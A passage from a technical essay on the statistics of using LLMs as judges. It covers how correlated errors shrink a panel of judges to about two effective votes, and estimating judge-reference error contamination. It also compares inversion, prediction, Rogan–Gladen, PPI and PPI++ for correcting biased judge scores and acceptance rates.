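In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine LLM judges from seven companies read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence in each pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. One hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the most common human label.

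The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. To show what this means for a group of judges, Kohli used a formula from survey sampling:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation. For nine judges this gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18, so the nine provide about as much information as two independent judges would. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The results on two similar data sets were 2.35 and 2.48, and on a task where judges chose the better of two answers the result was 1.99.

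All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on less than one pair. Their majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8 per cent.

Choosing judges from different companies hardly helps. The average correlation was 0.389 between judges from different companies and about 0.44 between judges from the same company. The most correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

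People seem to share fewer errors than LLM judges do. Kohli estimated that ten human labels were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. The comparison is a little unfair to the models because the human majority defines the correct answer. If most people make the same mistake, the judges that avoid it are counted as wrong. The labels also came from a large pool of people, and raters who train together may share more errors. Still, the difference is large enough to prefer a second human rating to a second LLM judge if the analyst can afford the rating.

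Models better than the judges in Kohli's study now exist, but their errors may not be more independent. Kim and colleagues compared the wrong answers of 71 models on multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models tended to agree more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies.

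Rao and Callison-Burch found similar overlap between LLM judges and Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text. They took Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of seven collections and checked three LLM judges' verdicts on those 84 items. The judges repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96.0 per cent. If the errors were independent, the expected figure would be 50.3 per cent. This baseline is high because it accounts for each judge's habits, such as general harshness, by using how often the judge gave that wrong answer to other items with the same criterion and human label. For Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5 and 47.9 per cent.

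Some of these shared errors may be errors in the human labels. If a human label is wrong, every judge that gives the right answer will seem to make the same mistake. On the collections with several raters, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items where the raters disagreed.

The same problem affects any study that measures judges' errors as differences from a noisy human score. The panel's error enters both judges' differences, so the differences are correlated even if the judges' own errors are not. In the running example this correlation is 0.44. For two judges like judge A compared with a single rater, it would be 0.67. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, and subtracted human ratings of the same pairs. The differences had a correlation of about 0.65 for a typical pair of models from different companies. Noise in the human ratings could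 account for most of that, so this correlation is much weaker evidence than the multiple-choice results. Kohli's results, like the multiple-choice ones, are fairly safe from this problem, because the majority vote of 100 people has little random error except on close cases.

With second ratings, an analyst can measure the judges' shared error without including the panel's noise. The covariance between the judges' errors is their total covariance minus the part due to the level:

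cov(A, B) − (slope of A) × (slope of B) × V(T) = 3.2 − 1 × 0.6 × 4 = 0.8.

The slopes and V(T) are estimated from the split panel, so both estimates depend on the raters' errors being independent. If the raters share an item error of variance 1 and the judges share no error, the formula gives a false covariance of 0.48.

None of these studies measured the covariance between judges' errors in essay scores, which the three-grader method needs. If that covariance were 0.39 in the running example, the method would give judge B a slope of 0.70 and understate the judge's compression by a quarter.

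### Estimating the error that judges share with the reference

The hardest case is an error that affects both the raters and the judges. Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, published in September, a month after the essay audit, offers a way to estimate it under strict conditions. The analyst needs at least two judges and at least two reference sets, meaning two separate sources of trusted scores for the same items. (The "anchor" in the title is a reference set, not an anchor item.)

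The model is

judge's score = level + C + judge's own error

reference score = level + λC + reference's own error,

after subtracting each source's average. C is the error that all the judges share on an item, and λ is how strongly it affects a particular reference set. A reference with λ = 0 is clean. One with λ = 0.5 contains half of the judges' shared error.

Let K be the covariance between two judges, R the covariance between the two references, and M₁ and M₂ the covariances of the judges' average with each reference. The model implies that

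K = V(T) + V(C)

R = V(T) + λ₁λ₂V(C)

M₁ = V(T) + λ₁V(C), and M₂ = V(T) + λ₂V(C).

If we subtract V(T) from all four covariances, K times R equals M₁ times M₂. Solving that equation for V(T) gives

V(T) = (K × R − M₁ × M₂) / (K + R − M₁ − M₂).

Suppose the levels have variance 4, the judges' shared error has variance 0.8, and the two references have λ of 0.5 and 0.25. Then K is 4.8, R is 4.1, M₁ is 4.4 and M₂ is 4.2. The formula gives (19.68 − 18.48)/(8.9 − 8.6) = 1.2/0.3 = 4, the true variance of the levels. V(C) is then 4.8 − 4 = 0.8, and λ₁ is (4.4 − 4)/0.8 = 0.5.

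Sunkavalli reports the result as the correlation between a reference's total error and C. If each reference has a total error variance of 1, the correlations are 0.45 and 0.22.

Unlike older methods, the new formula does not require either reference to be clean, meaning uncorrelated with the judges' shared error. Sunkavalli simulated a method that assumes one reference is clean and uses it to check a second, whose true correlation with that error was 0.5. The method gave 0.50 when the first reference was clean. When the first reference's own correlation was 0.6, the method gave about zero, so the badly contaminated second reference looked clean. The new formula gave 0.50 in both cases.

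The formula's denominator equals V(C)(1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂), which is zero if either reference contains all of the judges' shared error. The formula is therefore undefined when contamination is worst, and very imprecise near that point.

An error that affects every judge and every reference equally cannot be detected from the scores. Adding one with variance 0.5 to the example raises all four covariances by 0.5, and the formula then gives 4.5 for the variance of the levels and the same λ₁ and λ₂ as before. Sunkavalli proves that this holds in general and calls the error harmless because the estimated contamination is still right, but it matters to an analyst who wants to know whether judges and people both overrate confident wrong answers.

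The references must also share no error except through C. Two raters from the same panel may not meet this condition. Suppose the judges share an error of variance 0.8, the raters share a different error of variance 1, and neither error affects the other group. The formula then gives a variance of 4.44 for the levels and a negative correlation between the raters' errors and the judges', although the true correlation is zero. Two panels recruited and trained separately would be a better choice.

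The most damaging assumption for estimating bias curves is that every judge has a slope of 1. Judges A and B, compared with the two unbiased raters of the running example, have K = 2.4, R = 4 and M₁ = M₂ = 3.2. The denominator is 2.4 + 4 − 6.4 = 0, so the estimate is undefined. In Sunkavalli's test of six real LLM judges, the slopes ranged from 0.324 to 0.870.

The method also fails if all the scores are ordinal, meaning only their order is meaningful, as with a five-point rating scale. Ordinal models estimate the boundaries between scores separately for each grader, so they cannot compare the size of one grader's errors with another's. Sunkavalli shows that the same ordinal data can fit a contamination of 0.30 or 0.80 equally well, and that adding more ordinal references does not help. With ordinal judges and at least three finely scored reference sets, estimation is possible but imprecise.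 In a simulation with 431 items and errors drawn from real human raters, the average estimated contamination for a clean reference was 0.37.

Sunkavalli recommends a preliminary test for panels of three or more judges. If every judge has a slope of 1 and the same shared error, every pair of judges should have the same covariance. The test measures how much these covariances vary, and both real panels failed it.

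| Panel | Items | Variation in covariances | Highest value that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six LLM judges from six providers | 499 answers to maths and science questions | 0.175 | 0.064 |
| Three human raters | 431 stories | 0.589 | 0.247 |

For the six LLM judges, Sunkavalli constructed three artificial references with contaminations of 0, 0.4 and 0.7. Applying the formula despite the failed test gave estimates of 0.89, 0.96 and 1.03. Even the clean reference looked almost completely contaminated, and the last estimate exceeds 1, the maximum for a correlation. Dividing each judge's scores by its true slope improved the estimates to 0.02, 0.27 and 0.56. But this requires knowing which answers are correct, and the interval for the middle estimate still ran from −0.56 to 0.71.

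Passing the test is not conclusive either. In simulations with 500 items, it detected a moderate difference between judges only 23 per cent of the time. It also can't detect an extra error that affects all the judges equally but not the references. Such an error typically makes a contaminated reference look cleaner than it is. Judges that use the same prompt may well share one, and Sunkavalli advises against using the estimator on those judges.

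An ordinary factor model, which lets each judge have its own slope, also failed to recover the known contaminations. So analysts currently have no formula that shows whether a human panel is free of the judges' errors. They will probably learn more by changing the items, for example by scoring confident and hesitant versions of the same answer or including some items with known answers.

### The panel or the average of all graders

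Rajan proves that measuring offsets against the average of all graders, instead of against a single grader, halves the total variance of the estimated offsets when errors are independent and equally large. For example, with 100 items and three graders that each have a constant offset and an error variance of 1, the standard error of one offset falls from 0.14 to 0.08.

This gain doesn't help an analyst compare judges, because the reference cancels out when one judge's distance from it is subtracted from another's. The average only makes the distance from the reference more precise, and it does so by changing the reference.

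The gain is larger when the single reference is unusually noisy, as a small human panel may be. Rajan gives a formula for unequal noise, but it is correct only in special cases such as equal noise. For a reference with error variance 1, one other grader with error variance 4 and a single item, it gives a saving of 1.6, while direct calculation gives 2.5. The correct saving in total variance is

[S + (N − 1)²v] / (N × K),

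where v is the reference's error variance, S is the sum of the other graders' error variances, N is the number of graders and K is here the number of items.

These results assume that the judges' errors are independent, but LLM judges' errors are correlated. If nine judges each have an error variance of 1 and their errors correlate at 0.39, their average has an error variance of 0.46 instead of 0.11. The judge under test shares much of this remaining error, so comparing its scores with the average does not reveal the shared part.

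Shared bias is a bigger problem than shared random error, because averaging removes the graders' biases only if they centre on zero. If nine judges are each one point too harsh and the panel is unbiased, the average of the ten is 0.9 points too harsh. Measured against that average, each judge looks only 0.1 points too harsh and the panel looks 0.9 points too lenient. Adding more judges with the same bias makes the average even harsher.

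Using the average of the judges and the panel as the reference also hides compression that the judges share. If all nine judges have a slope of 0.6 and the panel has a slope of 1, the average has a slope of 0.64. Relative to that average, each judge has a slope of 0.94, which looks like almost no compression, and the panel has a slope of 1.56, so it seems to exaggerate the differences between weak and strong work.

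The panel is therefore the better reference for estimating a judge's bias, even if it is noisier than the judges. More anchor items reduce the effect of the panel's random error on the estimated offset, but they can't remove a bias that the judges share.

Rajan's argument for averaging does apply within the panel. Raters of the same kind differ in severity, but their differences are more likely to centre on zero than those of LLM judges. If the raters' personal offsets have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, a reference based on one rater will typically be wrong by about 0.5 points, the mean of two by about 0.35, and the mean of six by about 0.2. Having the same two raters score more items would not reduce this error, so an analyst who needs an accurate offset should spread the ratings over more people.

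## Correcting new scores

After estimating a judge's bias on the anchor items, an analyst can have the judge score a *target set* of new items that the panel never reads. The analyst can then correct those scores in two ways, which can give quite different results.

*Correction by inversion* takes the line that gives the judge's expected score at each level and solves it for the level. Judge B's line is 1.5 + 0.6T, so

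corrected score = (judge's score − 1.5) / 0.6.

*Correction by prediction* fits the panel's score as a function of the judge's score and reads off the result. For judge B, that line has a slope of 2.4/2.44 = 0.98 and passes through the two averages:

corrected score = 5 + 0.98 × (judge's score − 4.5).

If judge B gives an item 6.3, inversion returns 8.0 and prediction returns 6.8. Items at level 8 get 6.3 from judge B on average, but because of regression to the mean, the items that get 6.3 have an average level of 6.8.

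### Single items and averages

Prediction is more accurate than inversion for single items that resemble the anchors. Inversion divides the judge's random error by 0.6, which raises its standard deviation from 1 to 1.67. With prediction, the error has a standard deviation of 1.28.

For averages, however, inversion can be more accurate than prediction. Suppose that a better model wrote the target set, which has a mean level of 7. Judge B's average score is 1.5 + 0.6 × 7 = 5.7. Inversion converts this to 7.0, which is correct, but prediction converts it to 6.2. Prediction rests on the assumption that the new items have the same mix of levels as the anchors, in which case part of the high average would be due to chance. It therefore recovers only 59 per cent (the judge's reliability) of the rise from the anchors' mean of 5 to 7, and scoring more new items would not reduce this error.

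Prediction also makes estimates look more certain than they should. With 100 anchors and a very large target set, its 95 per cent interval is 5.8 to 6.6, which excludes the true average, while inversion's wider interval of 6.4 to 7.6 includes it.

Even on this target set, prediction has a smaller typical error than inversion for single items (1.52 against 1.67). Inversion would do better on single items only if the set's mean differed from the anchors' mean by more than 2.6 levels. So the choice depends on whether the analyst wants to report individual scores or an average.

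An analyst can get a correct average and still keep the typical error for single items at 1.28 by using inversion to find the set's mean level, which is 7, and then predicting each item's level as 7 + 0.98 × (judge's score − 5.7). The 0.98 is right only if the set's levels are as spread out as the anchors' were. To check this, the analyst can calculate the variance of the set's levels by subtracting the judge's error variance from the variance of the judge's scores and dividing by 0.6².

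### Comparing two models

Many analysts only want to know how much better one model is than another. A constant offset cancels when one average is subtracted from the other, but compression does not. In the table, model X's answers have a mean level of 5 and model Y's have a mean level of 7.

| | Model X | Model Y | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True mean level | 5.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| Judge A | 4.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
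| Judge B | 4.5 | 5.7 | 1.2 |
| Judge B after inversion | 5.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| Judge B after prediction | 5.0 | 6.2 | 1.2 |

Inversion divides the gap by the slope. The offset cancels, so the gap's standard error, about 0.23 with 100 anchors, comes only from uncertainty in the slope. Prediction barely changes the gap.

Deciding which of two models is better requires no correction if the judge has the same bias curve for both. The curves can differ greatly, though, as a later example shows.

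### Pass or fail

Pass/fail verdicts have the same structure. Epidemiologists have long used a correction by Rogan and Gladen (1978) to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and it is a form of inversion. A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of correct answers that it accepts, and its *specificity* is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. If θ is the true share of correct answers, then

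share accepted = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × θ.

This is a straight line with an offset of 1 − specificity and a slope of sensitivity + specificity − 1. Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

θ = (share accepted + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The judge from the section on anchor items, which accepts 90 per cent of correct answers and rejects 70 per cent of incorrect ones, has an offset of 0.3 and a slope of 0.6. It overestimates the accuracy of models that are less than 75 per cent accurate and underestimates the accuracy of those above. It would accept 54 per cent of answers from a model that is 40 per cent accurate and 66 per cent from one that is 60 per cent accurate, so a 20-point gap shrinks to 12. Any pass/fail judge that is better than chance but imperfect has a slope between 0 and 1, so its errors always compress the differences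 between models, whereas a judge using a rating scale can make errors without compressing them.

Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval for the corrected share. It starts from the variance

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)².

Here p is the share of the n target answers that the judge accepts. The sensitivity q₁ comes from m₁ correct calibration answers, and the specificity q₀ from m₀ incorrect ones. If the judge accepts half of 1,000 target answers, and people have marked 100 correct and 100 incorrect calibration answers, the estimate is 33 per cent with a standard error of 6 points. An unlimited target set would reduce the standard error only to 5.4 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the calibration answers.

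The interval can be too narrow when labels are scarce, so Lee and colleagues add one imaginary acceptance and one imaginary rejection to each calibration group, and about two of each to the target set. They simulated this judge 10,000 times at each of 21 true accuracies. At every accuracy, about 95 per cent of the intervals contained the true accuracy. Intervals around the raw acceptance rate almost never did, except at a few accuracies.

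The corrected estimate can still be less precise than one based on human marking alone. If people marked 200 of the target answers directly, the standard error would be 3.3 points instead of 6. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction beats direct marking with the same number of human labels. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85 per cent, even in the most favourable case, where the model being judged is right half the time. None of the seven judges they tested met their condition on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. The correction's main advantage is that an analyst can calibrate the judge once and reuse the result for many target sets.

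### Labelling part of the target set

If the panel can score a random sample of the target set itself, the analyst doesn't need to know the judge's slope. *Prediction-powered inference*, or PPI, estimates the average as

judge's average on the target set + average of (panel's score − judge's score) on the sample.

For judge B and the target set with mean level 7, this gives 5.7 + 1.3 = 7.0. The correction works however the bias varies with score level, because the sample measures the average bias for this exact mix of items.

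The judge's scores make the estimate more precise. If the levels in the target set have variance 4, the panel's scores have variance 5, but the paired differences have variance 2.64. With 100 sampled items and a very large target set, the PPI estimate has a standard error of 0.16, compared with 0.22 using the panel's scores alone. Without the judge, the panel would have to score about 190 items to match that precision.

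A refinement called PPI++ chooses how much weight to give the judge:

panel's average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on the target set − judge's average on the sample).

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge's scores. With a very large target set, the best λ is the slope from regressing the panel's scores on the judge's, which is 0.98 for judge B and 0.80 for judge A. PPI++ therefore uses the prediction line, but its random sample prevents the error that prediction alone would make when the mix of levels changes.

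Chen, Lu and colleagues compared these methods for pass/fail verdicts in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (January 2026). They proved that, with large samples, PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect, and that PPI++ with the best λ does at least as well as any standard alternative. In simulations with a judge that was right 60 per cent of the time on both passing and failing answers, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

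They also used real votes from Chatbot Arena, comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models. For each pair of models they had 414 to 494 human votes, and they used a tenth of them for calibration. Over 1,000 random splits, the average widths of the 90 per cent intervals for Claude's win rate were:

| Method | Average width |
|---|---|
| PPI++ | 0.27–0.30 |
| PPI | 0.35–0.44 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.76–0.96 |

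A win rate lies between 0 and 1, so the Rogan–Gladen intervals barely narrowed it down. Even the best intervals don't show that the judges helped. By the usual formula, the 41 to 49 human calibration votes alone would give an interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide. The two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, were often not much better than chance on these comparisons, so they seem to have added nothing to the human votes.

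Chen and colleagues favour PPI++ and Lee and colleagues favour Rogan–Gladen because they make different assumptions about the human-labelled items. Chen and colleagues assume that these items are a random sample of the target set, and leave other cases to future work. Lee and colleagues allow the share of correct answers to differ between the labelled items and the target set, and assume only that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. The table shows both assumptions applied to the judge with a slope of 0.6, with 200 human labels and a very large target set in which one third of the answers are correct.

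| Method | Standard error if the labels are a random sample of the target set | Estimate if the labels come from other answers, half of them correct |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 3.3 points | 50% |
| PPI | 3.2 points | 40% |
| PPI++ | 2.7 points | 44% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 4.9 points | 33% (correct) |

Every method is right on average in the middle column, and PPI++ is the most precise. Only Rogan–Gladen is right in the last column. PPI subtracts the judge's average bias on the calibration answers, which is the wrong amount for a weaker set of answers. Lee and colleagues found the same in simulations where they held the target accuracy at 50 per cent and varied the calibration accuracy from 25 to 75 per cent.

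### How much a judge adds to human labels

With the best λ and a very large target set, PPI++ multiplies the standard error by √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the judge's and the panel's scores. For judge B, r² is 0.47, so the standard error falls by 27 per cent.

Real judges often do much worse. In the worker-rating audit, Lyu and Thompson drew random samples of 5 to 50 per cent of the tasks. They estimated the average rating and the acceptance rate from the workers' ratings for the sampled tasks and the judges' scores for every task. When they recalibrated the judges' scores first, the typical estimate was no more precise than one from the workers' ratings alone, and the intervals were slightly wider. Giving the raw scores full weight made some estimates up to 1.8 times as variable. Choosing the weight from the data avoided that harm but helped little, because the judges'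 scores explained at most 8.5 per cent of the variance in individual ratings. By the formula, they could therefore reduce the standard error by at most 4.3 per cent.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests that r² should be at least 0.4 for a judge to be worth using in this way, and that a judge below 0.2 is too poor to use. An r² of 0.4 is equivalent to having 67 per cent more human labels, and an r² of 0.2 to 25 per cent more. Sunkavalli's judges of Portuguese essays had correlations of 0.47 to 0.56 (r² of 0.22 to 0.31), so they fall between the two limits and would be worth roughly 30 to 45 per cent more human scores. That may well justify the cost, since model calls are cheap. Arawjo's software also does not report results with fewer than 15 human labels.

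### Acceptance thresholds

Companies often want to know what share of the work is good enough. Correcting the scores and then counting how many reach the pass mark can give a badly wrong estimate of that share, even if the corrected scores have the right average.

Lyu and Thompson tested several corrections on the 32 judge configurations that covered nearly all the responses. They fitted each correction on some tasks and applied it to others. The errors in the table are differences from the workers' acceptance rate of 61.1 per cent.

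| Method | Median error in acceptance rate | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score of 7 or more | 24.0 points | 58.1 points |
| Offset correction, then threshold | 11.2 points | 35.2 points |
| Straight-line correction, then threshold | 11.6 points | 39.6 points |
| Isotonic correction, then threshold | 10.7 points | 39.6 points |
| Predicting acceptance directly | 0.0 points | 0.1 points |
| A constant that ignores the judge | 0.0 points | 0.0 points |

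The offset, straight-line and isotonic corrections all estimated the average rating to within 0.003 points, but their acceptance rates were wrong because predicted scores bunch around the average. If a judge's scores explain only a small part of the variation in ratings, the prediction for nearly every response is close to 7, and a tiny shift can move many predictions across the threshold.

Predicting acceptance directly avoids this. The analyst estimates the probability that a worker would accept a response with a given judge score, then averages the probabilities without rounding them to yes or no. A response with a 55 per cent chance of acceptance counts as 0.55 of an acceptance.

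In the last row, however, a constant equal to the workers' acceptance rate on the other tasks did just as well, so a correct overall rate is not evidence that the judge can distinguish acceptable responses from unacceptable ones.

Direct prediction also depends on the mix of levels. Suppose judge B's panel passes items it scores 7 or more, and levels and errors are normally distributed. The next table shows the pass rate each method would give after calibration on a very large set of anchors.

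| Method | Items like the anchors | Target set with mean level 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Panel's true pass rate | 19% | 50% |
| Judge's raw score of 7 or more | 5% | 20% |
| Predicted score of 7 or more | 10% | 30% |
| Inverted score of 7 or more | 22% | 50% |
| Predicting the panel's verdict directly | 19% | 36% |
| Rogan–Gladen, judge passes items it scores 5.7 or more | 19% | 78% |

Counting how many inverted scores pass gives the right answer for the target set only because the pass mark equals the set's mean. Inverted scores are more spread out than the panel's, so at any other pass mark the count would be too high or too low.

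The Rogan–Gladen result is surprising, because the method is meant to handle a change in the mix of passing and failing items. The problem is that the judge's sensitivity and specificity change too. The target set is better, so more of its failing items are near misses, which the judge often accepts. The judge wrongly passes 26 per cent of failing items in the target set, compared with 13 per cent among the anchors. Its sensitivity also rises, from 61 to 74 per cent. Lee and colleagues' assumption that these rates stay the same is therefore safer for answers that are plainly right or wrong than for a pass mark on a continuous scale.

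Using more categories should reduce the problem, because each category then contains items of similar quality. Lee and colleagues extend their correction to several categories. They estimate how often the judge gives each score to items in each human category, then invert that table of probabilities. They simulated 1,000 papers in six categories from "strong reject" to "strong accept". The true number of weak accepts was 250, the judge gave 312 and the corrected estimate was 265. But the corrected counts for the two middle categories varied three to five times as much between runs as the raw counts did, and rare categories need many calibration items.

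With judge B, the analyst could instead estimate the mean and variance of the target set's levels by inversion, add the panel's error variance, and calculate the share above 7. This gives the correct 50 per cent if the levels are normally distributed. If the panel can score a random sample of the target set, applying PPI to its pass/fail verdicts is simpler and does not depend on the shape of the distribution.

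### When bias depends on length or style

So far we have assumed that the judge's bias depends only on the item's level, but a judge may also favour long answers or certain kinds of formatting. A preference for length doesn't distort an average if the target set has the same mix of lengths as the anchors, because the estimated offset already includes the average effect of length. If the mix differs, part of the effect remains after correction. Suppose that judge B adds half a point to long answers, and half of the anchors at every level are long. The offset then includes 0.25 points for length. If a new model writes only long answers, the other 0.25 points remain in its average score, and inversion turns them into an error of 0.25/0.6, or 0.42 levels.

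Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, propose a model called Bridge that includes such features:

judge's hidden score = β × human hidden score + γ₁ × feature 1 + γ₂ × feature 2 + …

An ordinal model like those in the section on straight-line bias turns both hidden scores into ratings. To find the judge's hidden score, the researchers read the probability of each rating from the judge's output or ask the judge for a rating 50 times. They then fit the human ratings as a function of the judge's hidden score and the features.

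They applied Bridge to six LLM judges, using ratings of about 2,800 answers from BigGen Bench and votes on 5,000 questions from Chatbot Arena. In both collections, all six judges gave longer answers less credit than people did. On Chatbot Arena, the judges also gave less credit for creativity and more for bold text, and GPT-4.1 differed least from people. When they corrected the judges' ratings with 20 to 320 human labels, most of the improvement came from recalibrating the hidden score without using any features.

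The result for length is less reliable than it looks, because Bridge has no term for errors the judge makes on particular items for other reasons. Suppose that longer answers tend to be better, with a correlation of 0.5 between length and level. Judge A has no length bias, but its scores are noisy, so length helps predict the panel's score even when the judge's score is known. A model like Bridge would conclude that judge A deducts a third of a point for each standard deviation of extra length.

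Reversing the regression produces the opposite error. If the analyst fits judge A's score as a function of the panel's score and length, the noisy predictor is now the panel's score, and judge A seems to add a quarter of a point for the same extra length. Lyu and Thompson ran the regression in this direction, adjusting for the worker's rating, and found that one fine-tuned judge gave 0.54 points more per standard deviation of log length. Their result and Bridge's have opposite signs, and each has the sign that noise alone would produce. Judges may well respond to length, but neither study shows whether they reward or penalize it.

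A better check is to estimate the judge's bias curve separately for short and long anchors, allowing for the panel's noise in each group. The two curves for judge A would then agree. Lee and colleagues suggest the same approach for pass/fail verdicts, correcting each group separately and then taking a weighted average. Estimating separate curves needs more labels, since splitting 100 anchors into two groups of 50 raises the standard error of judge B's slope from 0.07 to about 0.10 in each group. The check is practical for one or two features that the analyst has reason to suspect, but not for dozens.

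### When bias depends on the model being judged

A judge's bias can also differ between the models it scores, perhaps because they make different kinds of mistakes or explain their answers differently. A comparison of two models is then wrong even if the judge doesn't compress scores. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how serious this error can be.

Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. A judge read each model's reasoning, without the final answer, and decided whether it led to the correct option. Fiedler took the true labels from the answer key and set aside a third of the questions for calibration. The table shows the biology results, in per cent, with Mistral Large as the judge. The corrected figures are medians from repeated resampling, so subtracting one from the other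 may not give exactly the difference shown.

| | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6 | 71.8 | +4.8 |
| Accepted by the judge | 69.9 | 82.6 | −12.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen, calibrated on Qwen 2.5 only | 24.4 | 57.7 | −33.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen, calibrated on each model | 57.5 | 57.7 | −0.2 |
| PPI++, calibrated on each model | 80.7 | 65.8 | +14.9 |

Gemma 3 was the better model, but the judge favoured Qwen 2.5, and using one calibration for both models made the error much larger. The shared calibration gave a difference of −33.0, with a 95 per cent interval from −49 to −19, so an analyst would have been confident in the wrong answer. With Gemma 4 as the judge, it gave −21.8.

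The judge accepted 98.8 per cent of Qwen 2.5's correct answers but only 74.6 per cent of Gemma 3's. A correction based on Qwen 2.5 therefore takes Gemma 3's rejected answers to be wrong when many are right. Fiedler derives the resulting bias in Gemma 3's accuracy:

[θ × (difference in sensitivity) − (1 − θ) × (difference in specificity)] / Qwen 2.5's slope.

Here θ is Gemma 3's true accuracy, and each difference is Gemma 3's value minus Qwen 2.5's. The formula gives [0.766 × (−0.242) − 0.234 × (−0.047)] / 0.38, or about −0.46. Dividing by the slope, 0.38, makes the error about 2.6 times as large. Inversion enlarges errors in scores the same way. If judge B were 0.3 points harsher on model Y than on model X at every level, inversion would turn those 0.3 points into half a level and give a gap of 1.5 levels instead of 2.

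Calibrating each model separately removes this bias, but the judge's slope for Gemma 3 was only 0.09. Rogan–Gladen divides by this slope, so its interval for the difference ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ is more stable because it gives a poor judge little weight and relies on the human labels. Its estimate had the right sign, but its interval of 6 to 24 points did not contain the true difference. Fiedler used a single split of the questions, so part of that error may be due to chance.

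PPI++ can't fix the bias from a shared calibration either. Fiedler shows that when the labels come from another model, PPI++ is unbiased only if λ equals 1 divided by the slope, which turns it into the Rogan–Gladen correction.

Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's slope for each model and the difference between the slopes, with intervals. These figures were a clear warning in biology but not in mathematics. In mathematics, the two models' slopes were not clearly different and their accuracy differed by only 0.3 points, but the shared calibration still put Gemma 3 significantly behind, by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other. When two models are nearly tied, a small difference between them in the judge's sensitivity or specificity is enough to make the comparison misleading.

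Arawjo found that ordinary significance tests on raw judge scores give too many false positives, even when the judge agrees closely with people. For many measures of agreement between numerical scores, Arawjo found that the risk is highest at what researchers call "almost perfect" agreement. This is probably because a judge with little random error measures a small bias between two models very precisely, so the bias easily becomes statistically significant.

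### Checks on held-out items

An analyst should test a correction on items that both the panel and the judge have scored but that were not used to fit it. The analyst should also keep all answers to the same question in one set, either fitting or test. Otherwise, a correction that fits quirks of particular questions can look more accurate than it would be on new questions.

To check a correction at different score levels, the analyst has to group the items, and the right grouping depends on the correction. The table shows two groups of held-out items for judge B. Both corrections are as good as they can be.

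| Group | Human average | Average after inversion | Average after prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items that judge B scored 6.3 | 6.8 (panel) | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| Items that rater 1 scored 8 | 7.0 (rater 2) | 7.0 | 6.2 |

Scores corrected by prediction should match the panel's average among items with the same judge score. Scores corrected by inversion should, on average, match rater 2's scores among items to which rater 1 gave the same score. Because of regression to the mean, each correction fails the other's test, so an analyst who used the wrong test would reject a good correction.

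Checks by model are simpler because the panel's random errors average out within each model's answers. For each model, the analyst subtracts the panel's average score from the average corrected score. If the model's mix of levels is similar to the anchors', the difference should be close to zero for both prediction and inversion. If the mix differs, it should be close to zero only for inversion. With judge B and 50 held-out items per model, the difference after inversion has a standard error of about 0.27, so the check reliably detects only errors of about 0.8 points or more.

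If the correction is meant for future models, the analyst should leave out one whole model at a time, fit the correction on the others and test it on the missing one. Splitting the items at random puts every model in both the training and test sets, so it doesn't test the correction on a new model. Lyu and Thompson's test responses came from new tasks and new workers but from the same 47 AI systems as the training responses, so their results don't show how well a correction would work for a new system.

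The check should also use the quantity that the analyst plans to report. When Lyu and Thompson showed one fine-tuned judge all the responses to a task together, along with scored examples, its rank correlation with the workers' individual ratings rose from 0.21 to 0.26. But its correlation with the workers' average ratings of whole tasks fell from 0.22 to 0.10. Both changes recurred on a separate set of tasks and workers. An analyst who checked only individual responses would have chosen the prompt that was worse at comparing tasks.

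A correction should also beat simple alternatives, such as a constant or the human labels on their own. If the correction fails for one model, the panel can score a random sample of that model's answers, and the analyst can use PPI++ for that model alone.
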